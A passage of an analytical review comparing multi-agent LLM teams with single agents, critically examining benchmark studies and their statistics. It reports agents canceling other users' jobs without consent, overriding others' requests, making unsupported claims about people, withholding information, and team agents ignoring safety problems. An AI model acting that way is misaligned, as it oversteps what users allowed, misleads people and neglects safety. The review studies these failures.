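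Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score passes two stricter statistical checks. One accounts for the similarity of configurations on the same benchmark, and the other for testing 19 coefficients at once. But that term's coefficient is positive, which means that teams also do well on tasks where one agent does well. The saturation effect, in which extra agents add less as the single agent improves, is measured by the product term. Its coefficient is −0.236, and it fails both checks (p = 0.105 and 0.084).

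A simpler test uses the scores on the two coding benchmarks, where Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 cases. Their results table gives the same figure, 15 of 16, if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four teams beats the single agent. The one miss was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent scored 65% and the decentralized team 70%, a difference of one task.

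Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams favors the teams. If all five systems were equally good, the best team would still beat the single agent about four times in five by chance. In three of the nine cases below the threshold, the winning margin was a single task. If we use the average of the four teams instead, the rule is right in 13 of 16 cases. In the other three, it predicted a gain but the average team did worse than the single agent.

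The evidence is stronger above the threshold, where even the best of the four teams failed to beat the single agent in six of the seven cases. Luck exaggerates this somewhat, because a single agent that happened to score well on 20 tasks is harder to beat, and a typical score in the table is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Still, the pattern is consistent across three companies' models.

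Workbench is an exception in the other direction. The single agent averaged 62.9%, well above the 45% threshold, but the decentralized team still scored 3.5 points higher. The published abstract is more cautious than the earlier version and calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

### Error amplification

Kim and colleagues use the phrase "error amplification" for two different measures. One is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from their average success rates, this ratio is 0.630/0.534, or 1.18, for the independent team and 1.01 for the centralized team.

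The other measure estimates, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work arises when coordination goes wrong. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed 53% of the time, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often.

Kim and colleagues' January 2026 summary for Google Research defines error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times. That figure is easy to misread because it suggests far more wrong answers than the experiment found. The measure also has little weight in the fitted equation, where neither its own term nor its product with the number of tools is distinguishable from zero.

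Single agents left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. This fell to 8.3% with a centralized team, because the orchestrator combined the findings, but stayed at 24.1% with an independent team. Coordination mistakes, such as misread messages or two agents claiming the same job, were rare in centralized teams (1.8%) and more common in hybrid teams (12.4%), which have the most complicated communication rules.

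### How well the equation predicts

The equation explains 37.3% of the variation in scores among configurations held out from fitting (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). Most of this has nothing to do with how agents coordinate, since a version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The first version of the study used only the four larger benchmarks and reported 0.513, so adding two more made the fit noticeably worse.

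The coordination measures could have added little. Kim and colleagues measured overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification once for each architecture and used the same values on every benchmark. With the number of agents, that makes six quantities that vary only by architecture. Five architectures can support at most four separate effects of this kind, so it is impossible to tell from the data which of the six matters.

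There is another problem with one of the paper's three main findings, that teams suffer on tasks with many tools. The finding rests on a term that multiplies efficiency by the number of tools and has a coefficient of −0.096. Efficiency is success divided by the relative number of turns, and the single agent has by far the highest. The negative coefficient therefore means that efficiency matters less as the number of tools grows, which would favor teams. The Workbench scores fit this interpretation, as does the paper's own worked example, where it recommends a decentralized team for a job with 16 tools. The term is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks (p = 0.205).

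Kim and colleagues also claim that the equation picks the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a version that uses only the model's ability. The held-out configurations come from the same six benchmarks and the same models, so the equation was fitted to other results from each benchmark. A better baseline would be to choose the architecture that usually wins on each benchmark, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

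The researchers also tried the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each model.

| Model | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid | Predicted for hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 | 48 | 39 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 44 | 50 | 44 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 48 | 40 | 40 | 56 |

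The scores favor teams more than the 2025 results do. Both Gemini models gained 14 points from their best team, while the best team in the main experiment gained three on the same benchmark. GPT-5.2, which started at 45%, gained only three points. With 100 questions per score, a gain of 14 points is about twice its standard error, and choosing the best of four teams exaggerates the gain.

Two smaller experiments tested team size and mixing strong and weak models. Kim and colleagues conclude from the number of turns that each agent's share of the budget becomes too small beyond three or four agents, although Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Centralized teams that mixed strong and weak models, from the same company or different ones, scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made only of the stronger model. Mixed decentralized teams scored two points higher. In all three companies'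 model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by two to five points.

### Teams that a program designs

Kim and colleagues' experiment used architectures designed by people, but other researchers have built programs that design a team for a given benchmark or question, in the hope of finding better architectures. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six of these programs against a majority vote over five chains of thought from the same model. The six include AFlow, which searches for workflows by trial and error, and MAS-Orchestra, in which a trained orchestrator picks the workers. Two of the six came from the same Salesforce research group as the paper, so the group is partly criticizing its own work.

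With GPT-5, the best automatic team on each benchmark compared with the vote like this:

| Benchmark | One pass | Vote of five | Cost of vote | Best automatic team | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (168 tasks) | 43.9% | 57.1% | $286 | 56.0% (DyLAN) | $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (268 tasks) | 83.3% | 83.9% | $67 | 81.6% (MaAS) | $126 |
| SMFR (588 tasks) | 48.5% | 57.0% | $478 | 63.0% (MAS-Orchestra) | $910 |

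The automatic teams rarely beat the vote, and they cost more when they did. The paper's figure of up to ten times the cost applies to the more expensive systems. DyLAN, which ranks its agents and keeps the best ones, cost less than the vote on SWE-bench Lite and scored one point lower. The costs also include the search for a design, which a developer would pay for only once when using the finished design on many more tasks.

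Jwalapuram and colleagues' results table favors the vote because it reports the vote's best score from the baseline runs that came with each team's software, but each team's average over three runs. The differences of one or two points are therefore too small to rank the systems. On hard mathematics questions, which need no tools, several teams did beat the vote with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The test is also weaker on tool use than its list of benchmarks suggests. A single pass of GPT-5 solved 83.3% of BrowseComp-Plus, while Kim and colleagues' single agents averaged 32% on a set of the same name with web tools, so the two studies must have set up the task very differently. Jwalapuram and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agents in complex command-line environments or with live services.

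Their most useful contribution is an explanation of why the automatic teams did no better. They read the designs and transcripts and found that many teams had turned into votes:

| System | What it is meant to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| DyLAN | Let experts with different roles discuss | GPT-5 agents agreed at once in over 90% of cases |
| AFlow | Search for a good workflow | Half of 14 final designs ran one prompt three times and combined the answers |
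| MAS-Zero | Improve a team over five rounds, then pick the best answer | The judge took an answer from those later rounds less than 15% of the time |
| MaAS | Match the workflow to the question | On BrowseComp-Plus, 74% of its steps were a single direct call |

DyLAN scored 53.4% on science questions when its agents had the roles of physicist, chemist and biologist, and 54.4% when they all had the same general role. For ADAS, another of the six, the builders told the researchers that they had evaluated every candidate design on the test questions and reported the best. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simulation of this error, a search over useless designs still produced an apparent gain.

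### A hand-built team and ordinary code

One explanation for these results is that the benchmarks gave teams no work to divide. Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore wrote Synthetic Multi-Hop Financial Reasoning (SMFR), a benchmark whose problems can be divided. Each problem gives a month of real share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. Every investor also has one unfinished trade in the same company. In some problems they have bought shares but not yet sold them, and in others they have sold shares but not yet bought them. The model must find the dates on which each investor could have completed the trade and reached a target profit, and then identify which investor has the earliest or latest such date.

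In the printed example the purchase is missing. The target is 1%, and George sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84. His finished trades cost about $52,627 and made $957. Buying the missing shares at a price $p$ adds to his costs as well as reducing his profit, so he needs

$$957 + 64\,(184.84 - p) \;\ge\; 0.01\,(52{,}627 + 64p)$$

which gives $p \le 189.67$. Nvidia closed at or below that price on December 29, the first day in the list. Michael could pay at most $181.82 and has to wait until January 20, and Kevin could pay at most $165.97, which never happened. George wins.

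Jwalapuram and colleagues designed a team by hand for this task. One agent reads the question and lists the investors, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. A second finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the arithmetic for one investor at a time. An ordinary Python program starts the agents, processes the investors in parallel, gives each agent only the text it needs, and compares the dates at the end.

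| Model | One pass | Vote of five | Hand-built team | Cost of vote | Cost of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 22.1% | 22.6% | $170 | $245 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.9% | 26.1% | 36.1% | $15 | $5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.5% | 57.0% | 96.5% | $478 | $555 |

GPT-5's score rose from 57.0% to 96.5%, at a cost only 16% above the vote's. The gain can't be credited to the three agents alone, because three things changed at once: a person who knew the task wrote the plan, a program took over the coordination and the final comparison, and each model call saw only part of the problem.

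Code can't explain the whole improvement, because the same code barely helped GPT-4o. The model still has to read the trades correctly and do the sums. The problems have 4.2 investors on average. If an answer is right only when every investor's dates are right, GPT-5's score of 96.5% implies roughly 99% accuracy per investor, the vote's 57.0% implies about 88%, and GPT-4o's score implies about 70%. Doing the investors one at a time could plausibly raise accuracy from 88% to 99%, because each calculation is short and separate.

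Separate contexts are a less likely explanation than they first appear. Jwalapuram and colleagues describe the task as heavy in context, and their appendix mentions texts of more than 50,000 tokens. But by their own statistics, the average problem is about 4,300 tokens long, and the largest ones average about 5,800. These estimates probably undercount the tokens in numbers, but even a problem several times as long would be short for a current model.

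Jwalapuram and colleagues did not test a single agent that could run Python. They compared a team that had a program to organize its work with models that had to do everything in text. The researchers generated the reference answers with a program, so anyone who extracts the trades and prices from the text can compute the winner exactly. GPT-5 could write that program itself. In Wu and colleagues' AutoGen experiment, letting one agent run code raised GPT-4's score on competition mathematics by 14 points, and SMFR is better suited to code than those problems are. A single agent with Python would probably recover much of the team's 39-point gain.

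The result shows that a good plan for the task helps more than a general-purpose search for one. The best automatic team got six points on the same benchmark with the same model.

### One agent that follows the team's plan

A single agent can also follow a team's plan. Xu and colleagues' *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* had one agent play each role in turn within a single conversation, and scores barely changed. Most of the benchmarks were short questions, but one, TravelPlanner, requires a model to plan a trip under constraints using tools. There, one GPT-4o mini agent playing every role matched the success rate of the separate agents and cost less.

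Xu and colleagues then built OneFlow, which designs workflows suited to a single agent. One model proposes a change to improve the score, a second tries to make the proposal cheaper to run, and the program records the results of each test on a small validation set. After 20 rounds, it tends to produce workflows with fewer agents and longer instructions. On the programming problems in HumanEval, the resulting workflow scored 92.1% when run as a single conversation and cost $0.02 for the test, while AFlow's team scored 90.1% and cost $0.20.

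Much of the saving from using one conversation depends on caching, where the provider stores its computations for text the model has already read. Xu and colleagues couldn't observe the cache behind GPT-4o mini, so they assumed an ideal one and counted each token in the final conversation once. Providers usually charge something for cached text, so the real saving would be smaller. When they ran the open model Qwen3 8B on their own machines, with a real cache, AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds per problem with one agent and 55.0 with several. The single agent was also more accurate (90.5% against 86.8%), probably because it could see everything the earlier roles had written.

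Workflows that combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly scored lower than the better model's own workflow. On reading questions, for example, the mixture scored 85.5 and Haiku alone 87.5. Simulating a mixed team in a single conversation is also limited, because one model can't imitate a better one and the cache doesn't carry over between models.

### One shared set of rules

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed a different source of unfairness. Framework builders usually use their own prompts, tools and scoring, so a gain may come from any of these. Their system, BenchAgent, runs a single agent and six published team designs with the same tools and scoring. All of them use GPT-4.1, and each ran three times on 3,302 tasks from ten reasoning, coding and tool-use benchmarks.

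Only one of the six teams, EvoAgent, beat the single agent overall. EvoAgent, which generates its agents as it goes, scored 79.7% against 76.7% and was ahead in all three runs. The other five trailed by 1.7 to 8.8 points, but two of them could have truthfully reported a large gain by publishing only one benchmark. Debate scored 9.7 points higher than the single agent on HumanEval but 2.0 points lower overall, and it used 1.39 times as many tokens. ChatEval scored 22.3 points higher on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, but it trailed overall and used 4.34 times as many tokens.

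EvoAgent's three-point advantage with GPT-4.1 is real in this setup, since it held up over three runs of thousands of tasks. The study used only one model, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would survive with a stronger one. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, suggest it might not, because they found that the accuracy gap between teams and single agents narrows as models improve, while the cost gap widens. The narrowing accuracy gap agrees with the stronger half of Kim and colleagues' threshold, and with the Salesforce benchmark, where teams lost most of their advantage when the worker was a stronger model. Gao, Li and colleagues recommend sending each request to whichever of the two suits it.

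### Why some comparisons favor teams

The studies' findings agree more than their headlines suggest. When steps depend on each other, dividing them among agents does more harm than good, as in Plancraft. Coding on real projects comes close to this case, and Kim and colleagues' teams lost between 1 and 8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Splitting a programming job between two agents can hurt performance much more than adding helpers to one agent. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs.

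Teams do well in three situations in these experiments, but the researchers left out a single-agent control in each. In finance, the team could follow several leads while the single agent had 10 iterations. On SMFR, the team came with a program and a plan. The third situation is a heavy workload, where many separate jobs arrive together.

In a clinical workload study by Klang and colleagues, a single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6% as the number of tasks increased, while the accuracy of a team with an orchestrator fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. The team's lead grew from 17.5 to 48.7 points. This fits Tran and Kiela's argument that a team can do better when a single agent uses a long context poorly.

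The tasks in such a batch don't depend on one another, however, so a developer could split them without an orchestrator. A plain program could start a new single agent for each task and collect the answers. Each agent would have the same short context as a worker in the team, and no model would read another's messages. If that program did as well as the team at every load, the gain would come from dividing the work, and the team's messages would have added only overhead. The team's 25-point fall suggests that an orchestrator also does worse with a long list of jobs, a problem that a program looping over the list would not have.

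## Recorded failures of agent teams

A score can show that a team did worse than a single agent, but not where its run went wrong. To find the mistakes, researchers use transcripts, which record every message, action and result. Kim and colleagues calculated their error amplification figures by counting tokens in transcripts, while other researchers have read them in full and labelled the mistakes.

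A transcript can show that a reviewer approved a program without running it, or that one agent didn't pass on a fact another needed, but not whether a single agent would have failed the same task in the same way. A collection of failed runs also doesn't show how often the same mistakes occur in successful ones. If agents repeat themselves in 30% of both failed and successful runs, the repetition probably isn't causing the failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies mistakes in discussions between agents, covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer after several rounds, and lists this as a limitation.

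### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known list of team failures. The final version covers more than 1,600 transcripts from seven frameworks: MetaGPT, ChatDev, AG2 (an offshoot of AutoGen), HyperAgent, AppWorld, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The tasks include writing programs, repairing software, solving mathematics problems and answering GAIA questions.

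The researchers started without a list. Annotators read 150 transcripts, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, noted whatever went wrong and grouped their notes into types. Three annotators then labelled the same few transcripts separately, compared results, rewrote unclear definitions and repeated the exercise. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

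where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The average kappa was 0.88. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, that corresponds to agreeing on 94% of labels.

OpenAI's o1 model then labelled more transcripts than people could have. Its labels matched the human ones with a kappa of 0.77. It missed about 23% of the failures that people had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were ones that people had not marked.

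The table gives each type's share of all the failures recorded. One transcript can contain several, so these are not shares of runs.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
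| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

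An AppWorld transcript shows an agent withholding information. A supervisor agent needed to log in to a phone app. A second agent had read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but never told the supervisor. The supervisor tried an email address, didn't ask why the login failed, and eventually gave up. A single agent that had read the documentation would have had the rule in its own history.

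Another example, from the software frameworks, is less clearly a team's mistake. The user asked for a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but the finished program asked for pairs of board coordinates. In a ChatDev run, the agents checking a chess program confirmed that the code compiled but didn't test it against the rules of chess, so they missed bugs that appeared during play. A single model could misread the same request or do an equally shallow check.

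### Which failures need a team

Only two of the 14 failure types, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent by definition. Together they account for less than 3% of the recorded failures. Nearly two-thirds of the failures classed as misalignment between agents are cases where an agent contradicted its own reasoning or drifted off the task, which a single agent can also do.

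Single agents make these mistakes too. Yao and colleagues' ReAct agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. In the studies that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed, programming agents in long conversations reread files and retried tool calls that had already failed, and web agents lost track of their goal and fell into loops. When a request left out a required value, models tended to make one up instead of asking the user, much as agents in a team fail to ask each other for missing information.

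Teams and single agents may still make such mistakes at different rates. A team could easily repeat more steps, for example, because its agents may not have the full record of what the others have done. Testing this would require running a single agent on the same tasks with the same model and having the same annotators label its transcripts. Cemri and colleagues didn't include that control, so the shares they report show how teams fail but not how much of the failure comes from using a team.

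Some failures come from the framework's software and happen before any teamwork begins. AgentVerse's recruiter has to list a set number of experts in an exact format, which a single agent never has to do, and a reply in the wrong format ends the run without an answer. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing team designs, classified AgentVerse's failures with the small model Qwen2.5 14B. Format errors caused 53% of them on MMLU-Pro and 57% on MATH. The figure was 22% on a set of science questions, but that row of the table adds up to 102%. A more tolerant program or a more careful model might remove most of these errors without changing how the team works.

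The types of failure Cemri and colleagues found also appear with newer models. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game that required them to gather resources and make objects over more than 50 rounds. The best of the four models tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 52.0% of the tasks. The agents failed to communicate, confused their roles and lost track of shared plans. Because each character has different abilities, the game has no natural single-agent baseline, so the score doesn't separate the difficulty of cooperating from the difficulty of the game.

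### Repairing the prompts or the structure

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two of the systems. The first was an AG2 team of two agents, one with access to Python, that solves school mathematics problems. In one version, they rewrote the prompts to include an explicit checking step. In another, they replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and allowed only the verifier to end the conversation. They ran each version six times on 200 problems.

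The second system, ChatDev, received two repairs. One clarified the agents' roles so that a junior agent could no longer end a discussion that a senior agent should decide. The other let work return to earlier phases until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the programmer agent had dealt with every review comment.

| Version | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o | ChatDev, whole programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
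|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 84.3% | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Better prompts | 89.8% | 89.0% | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New structure | 85.5% | 88.8% | 40.6% | 91.5% |

ChatDev's gains on whole programs were the largest, but the test included only 32 programs. The original version got 8 right, and the repaired versions got 11 and 13. On AG2, rewriting the prompts worked at least as well as adding an agent. Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple repairs are not enough and that teams need deeper changes to their design.

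Telling a model to check its work, or sending work back until it passes a review, can help a single agent too, as AgentVerse's Solo version showed. The repair experiments had no single-agent baseline, so they show that the original teams were badly set up, but not that a well-organized team is better than a single agent.

### One agent for each user

In all of these frameworks the agents share a goal, because one person gave the team its task. But agents that belong to different people increasingly meet in shared codebases, calendars and budgets, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents are bad at dealing with other agents as independent peers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this situation and included the control that Cemri and colleagues' study lacks.

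The study that introduces the MAMUBench benchmark tested agents in 77 scenarios across four environments. In each scenario, several simulated users want something from a resource that can't satisfy them all. In one version, a single coordinator agent receives every user's request and handles everything. In another, each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other, while in a "silent" version they can't. The study usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario, with up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Qwen3.8 Max. The benchmark being released contains 74 of the scenarios.

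The teams did worse than the coordinator in every environment. These are the results for the two Claude models in the three environments that score overall success:

| Environment | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, % of best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue of code changes | Value of merged changes, % of best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
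| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked, % | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth environment, where assistants arrange group meals and trips, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Extra resources for the coordinator don't explain the gap. One pass through MAMUBench with Opus 5 takes about 5.4 billion tokens across all arrangements. The teams that can talk use about 3.4 billion of those, more than the other arrangements combined.

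### Stalling over a shared budget

One budget scenario shows how the losses arise. Four researchers have 92 jobs queued overnight that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs supply evidence for an executive decision on Monday. Viktor has ten runs for a paper, each adding less than the one before. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and he says to drop as many as necessary. Rosa's large job can wait until Friday. A sensible plan would run all of Nadia's jobs and about five of Viktor's, using 99 million tokens.

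All 92 jobs start automatically within 25 minutes and, by the rates in the scenario's files, together use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If no one intervened, they would exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Most need 15 hours to finish, and none would be complete by then. Someone therefore has to cancel work early, but each agent has been told only about its own user's jobs. Without messages, teams of Opus 5 agents reached 7% of the best possible value and teams of Sonnet 5 agents reached 2%.

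Messages helped, but many agents never acted. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took at least one action, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Larger teams also scored lower, and the drop was most closely associated with spending on jobs that never finished. Idle agents do less harm when the default outcome is acceptable, so the size of this loss depends partly on how the researchers built the scenarios.

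Some agents did act, but by canceling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because canceling or shrinking jobs at least reduced the workload.

Teams with a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, beat the leaderless team at every team size, whether the lead alone controlled the jobs or only gave advice. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator. But every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only "Do your best for everyone". A coordinator with the lead's instructions would be a fairer comparison and might regain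 the advantage.

The code queue has the same problem on a smaller scale. In one scenario, four code changes need 130 minutes on the only test machine, and the release closes in 105 minutes. The agents know that one change has to wait, but not which one. Teams merged the more valuable change first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. Adding a lead that announced the priority order and dropped the last change raised both Claude models to 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once each was told the order, so they had been missing the priority order rather than a lead.

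### Missed patients

At the clinic, up to 52 agents each represent one caller. The calendar is full, so fitting in an urgent patient means moving a routine appointment, then rebooking and notifying the patient who lost it. In half the scenarios an urgent patient gives all the relevant facts in one call, while in the rest the facts arrive over two to five calls, sometimes from a relative.

With some models, splitting the facts hurt teams much more than coordinators. When the facts were split, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's team fell from 92.8% to 56.9%, while its coordinator's fell from 96.8% to 92.6%. Failure to pass on information didn't explain most of the Opus 5 team's misses, because in 80% of the split cases it missed, some agent had every fact by the end. Opus 5 agents tended to book a later day to avoid displacing anyone, and Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list, self-care advice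 or the emergency department.

Letting the agents message each other didn't generally help. Opus 5's team scored 81.0% without messaging and 69.5% with it on the same runs. Agents that couldn't send messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

Three instructions fixed much of the problem. Agents were told not to substitute anything for a same-day visit, to act on information that comes through another caller, and to book before ending the call. This raised Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3% and Sonnet 5's from 65.3% to 91.8%, well above both coordinators' scores. But the coordinators didn't have these instructions, and much of the gain comes from a clearer booking policy, which a single agent could also follow.

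### Messages that arrive too late

In the group bookings, one user makes a request that affects everyone, such as paying more than an even share of the rent so others can pay less, or eating early because of a medication schedule. An agent then edits and commits the shared order or booking.

The request was sent to the agent that made the final commitment in 94% to 99% of runs, but it was in that agent's context when it committed in only 47% to 67%. Messages arrive as new turns, so an agent can check out before it has received them. The group honored the request in 56% to 68% of runs when the agent had seen it and in 19% to 36% when it hadn't. Late delivery can't fully explain the failures, because the group often failed to honor the request even when the agent had seen it.

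In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, an agent also removed something another user had asked for or added something another user had declined. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent made a claim about a person that nothing available to it supported. The study doesn't show that either behavior caused the lower scores. Claude models also labelled the unsupported claims, as well as consent in the budget scenarios, and nobody checked those labels against human judgment. A program computes the outcome scores from the logs, so they don't have this weakness.

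Paliskara and colleagues tested repairs by rerunning group bookings that had failed:

| Change | Opus 5: request honored | Sonnet 5: request honored |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain rerun | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and owners' approval | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Adding a lead appeared to fix nearly half of Opus 5's failures, but rerunning the same team did just as well, which is why the plain rerun is an essential control. The lead had helped a great deal with the budget, but it did not help here because it too could check out before reading its messages. Written rules against overriding others and checking out early improved the Claude teams' results, but they stayed well below the coordinator's.

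### What each design can establish

Cemri and colleagues' transcripts come from teams built for a single shared goal, the case most developers have in mind when choosing between one agent and several. The transcripts show which mistakes to look for, but not which ones a single agent would avoid. Paliskara and colleagues can attribute a loss to splitting the users among agents because the coordinator handled the same requests with the same resources. Their result is less useful to someone who controls the whole system and could use the coordinator instead. It matters more to the operator of a shared calendar or codebase, who can't make strangers use the same agent but can block an agent's checkout until it has read its messages.

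The simulated users also limit what the second study shows. Nadia's replies during the night are prepared messages, such as a request to drop the highest-numbered jobs if not everything fits. A real researcher who saw the budget running out could phone Viktor, so the study's losses may be larger than they would be in an office.

A third study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026), combines a shared goal with a single-agent control, but measures safety instead of success. It compared single agents and teams on ten consulting proposals and two software projects (a tool for prioritizing patients with suspected sepsis and a news recommender). Single agents met safety standards that teams of the same model did not. The gap showed no clear trend as models became more capable, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

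Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Having agents criticize each other's work or coordinate in a group chat didn't reliably help. Teams returned to single-agent behavior when one agent was explicitly responsible for the safety of the whole system, or when a coordinator published a document listing the safety requirements.

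## Teams of recent frontier models in trials and in use

The 2023 frameworks used fixed teams, so every request passed through the same roles in the same order. In OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the user gives a task to one agent, which can start others while it works. Companies that sell agents have argued since 2025 about when using multiple agents helps, and in 2026 several groups tested this on recent models.

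### How a lead agent uses subagents

The lead agent starts a subagent with a tool call that describes the job, and gets a report back. In Codex, subagents work on the same files as the lead, and the lead can send a subagent more work after it reports (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*). The lead in Codex can start subagents only if the user's prompt allows it, and one sentence in the prompt is enough. In Claude Code, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, and Claude hands over a task when it matches a subagent's description, according to Anthropic's documentation.

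MetaGPT runs its architect agent on every request, even for a program that needs no design. A lead agent can instead do a small task alone, and for a large one it can create roles that no developer foresaw. But this makes the division of labor depend on the lead's judgment. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The engineers then added rules to the lead's prompt that called for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

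That research system searches the web and a user's documents. The lead agent thinks through the question and saves its plan outside its context, because the program cuts the context once it passes 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents at once, each with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and limits on what to cover. A citation agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources. The lead waits for the whole batch of subagents to finish, so one slow subagent delays the rest of the work, and the lead can't redirect a subagent that has gone wrong.

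### The dispute of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an argument against multi-agent systems. Anthropic described its multi-agent research system the next day.

Anthropic argues that teams suit research because nobody can list the steps in advance and a broad question has many directions that agents can follow at the same time. Each subagent fills its own context with search results and passes on only what matters, so together they can read far more than one agent could. On an internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. That is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split the work into separate tasks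 and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Anthropic's engineers concluded that teams work mainly because they help "spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In their data, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat. A team uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as one agent. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%. Upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

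By this account, the 90.2% gain comes largely from a bigger budget. Anthropic didn't report results for a single agent with the team's budget, so the test can't separate the effect of the lead's coordination from that of extra reading. Anthropic split the work because one agent might not be able to hold that much text at once. But one company's board members don't depend on another's, so a plain program could start a fresh agent for each company and combine the lists. Part of the gain may also come from speed, since Anthropic's subagents called three or more tools at the same time, but a single agent can do that too.

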